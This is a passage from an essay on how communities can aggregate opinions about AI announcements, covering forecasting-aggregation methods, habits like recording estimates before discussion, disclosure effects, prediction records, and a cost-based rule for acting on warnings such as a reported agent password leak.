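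| Method | How it combines opinions | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | Every estimate counts the same | The estimates |
| Small group | Averages the top few by past accuracy | Comparable past forecasts with known outcomes |
| Cooke's weights | Favours well-calibrated experts who give narrow ranges | Seed questions and a range from each expert |
| Surprisingly popular | Picks the answer with more votes than people predicted | A vote, and each voter's prediction of the vote |

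On the day of an AI announcement, a reader usually has none of the data in the last three rows. About the best they can do is average the views of a few people who have looked at different evidence, giving each equal weight. A research group or newsletter could do better by collecting its readers' votes and predictions within a day or two, and by keeping records so that it can pick a small group later.

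None of these methods removes an error that everyone shares. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience guessing how many Roman emperors there were. The average guess was 19.5, far below the correct answer of 134, probably because people could think only of the famous ones. Averaging more such guesses wouldn't have helped.

### Habits that could help a community

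The easiest habit is to write down an estimate before reading anyone else's. In laboratory experiments, people's answers moved together once they could see one another's, which supports the reasoning behind this habit. Those experiments didn't test whether an online community that adopted it would judge AI news better. Discussion can also help. In the experiment that Stafford describes, groups of five discussed each question and agreed on an answer, and the average of the groups' answers was better than the average of individual guesses. People could write down an estimate, discuss it in small separate groups, and then compare results.

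People may stick too closely to an estimate they have written down. Mannes and colleagues cite studies in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards another person's estimate, when moving halfway would usually have been better. The written estimate should count as one among several in the average.

People who ask for opinions can also avoid giving their own first. Jessica Reif, Soll and Richard Larrick had participants estimate the height of a building and then choose how to ask someone else about it, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. About 40% chose a question that included their own estimate. Three-quarters of those who wanted to look competent did so, compared with one-quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the answer. Soll suggests saying that one has an answer in mind but would like to hear the other person's first. A journalist who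 asks a professor "Is this as big as Karpathy thinks?" makes the mistake Soll warns about, by giving Karpathy's opinion before hearing the professor's.

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, has offered its readers an "anti-kibitzer" setting that hides who wrote a comment and how many votes it has. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether this improves readers' judgment. The experiments with the Nobel laureate's paper and the song downloads are good indirect evidence that it would, because they show that names and popularity counts affect people. But names can also carry useful information. Readers of Bloom's reply to Weil, for example, needed to know that Bloom ran the website. It is probably best to form a view of a comment before looking at who wrote it.

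*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recommends that people name the source of a claim when they repeat it, admit when they are deferring, and share the probability they held before hearing from others. Someone who can't defend a view in detail can name the person they trust and invite critics to argue with that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a visible error in the argument. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals as a set, but naming sources at least lets readers notice when five posts rely on the same one.

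Disclosing a financial interest can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more the higher the estimate was. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure still helps a reader estimate how often someone would praise a weak result, but the reader has to discount the praise enough, and it is better to find someone without the interest.

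The evidence for dated prediction records is stronger, because the small-group method depends on them and has worked on decades of economic forecasts. For AI commentary, forecasters would have to state in advance what counts as success. A prediction like "outside mathematicians will confirm at least eight of the ten solutions as new by 1 December, 70%" is easy to score, unlike "This changes everything", which is too vague. Someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring, ideally without knowing whose prediction it is.

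Such records take a long time to become informative. Suppose one commentator praises 30% of lesser results and another praises 15%. A researcher would need to see how each reacted to about 120 lesser results to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until then, a record is more useful for identifying terrible commentators than for ranking good ones.

Communities could also revisit first reactions after set periods, such as three months and a year. They should pick the reactions at random or include all of them, since people otherwise remember only the most embarrassing. A review of the Erdős affair after a year would have caught the columnists' mistake as well as Weil's. There seems to be no controlled test of whether such reviews make people more careful, but they take little effort and would give readers the past reactions they need to estimate likelihood ratios.

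### When a warning can't wait

One objection is that waiting for independent checks takes time, and the delay could be disastrous if someone is warning that an AI system is doing serious harm. Lewis concedes that modest people are slow to accept a new argument because they wait for the experts to accept it first.

People can act on a warning without believing it. Suppose an expert says that a popular coding agent is leaking passwords, and a company estimates a 14% chance that this is true. A leak would cost the company $100,000, and switching the agent off until someone has checked would cost $2,000 and prevent the loss. The company should switch it off even though the warning is probably false, because a 14% chance of losing $100,000 is worth paying up to $14,000 to avoid. Replacing the agent permanently would cost $50,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is above 50%.

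Acting on a warning is generally worthwhile when the probability that the warning is true exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. People therefore need much less evidence to take a minor step they can undo than to take a major or permanent one. When Karpathy advised his readers not to run the software behind Moltbook's agents, they could switch it off for the weekend and lose almost nothing, and Wiz published its findings on the Monday.

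The same applies to good news. If a hospital hears that a new model reads scans better than doctors, it can try the model alongside its radiologists for a month, but it shouldn't stop training radiologists just because a famous scientist is excited.

The rule is harder to apply to warnings about human extinction, because even a tiny probability multiplied by such an enormous loss seems to justify almost anything. But the rule assumes that the action would prevent the loss, and drastic actions can create dangers of their own. If a careful company stopped work on its own, a less careful rival might take the lead. Coxon said Anthropic's staff justified racing this way. So people have to consider how much a proposed step would reduce the risk as well as how bad the outcome would be. In July, AI company employees asked for tools for slowing development. Building them would require far less sacrifice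 than a long slowdown, and would make one possible if the evidence of danger grew stronger.

Waiting to act isn't always the reversible choice. A week's delay in publishing a model's weights is easy to undo, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Temporary measures can also outlast their reasons, so it helps to decide at the start when a measure will end and what evidence would justify extending it.

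People who take precautions should say how likely they think the danger is. If a well-known laboratory switches off an agent without explanation, others will reasonably assume it has found a problem, and may switch off their own agents too. A third group could then take all this caution as confirmation of a problem. The laboratory can prevent that by announcing that it puts the chance of a problem at 14% and is switching the agent off because little would be lost by doing so.
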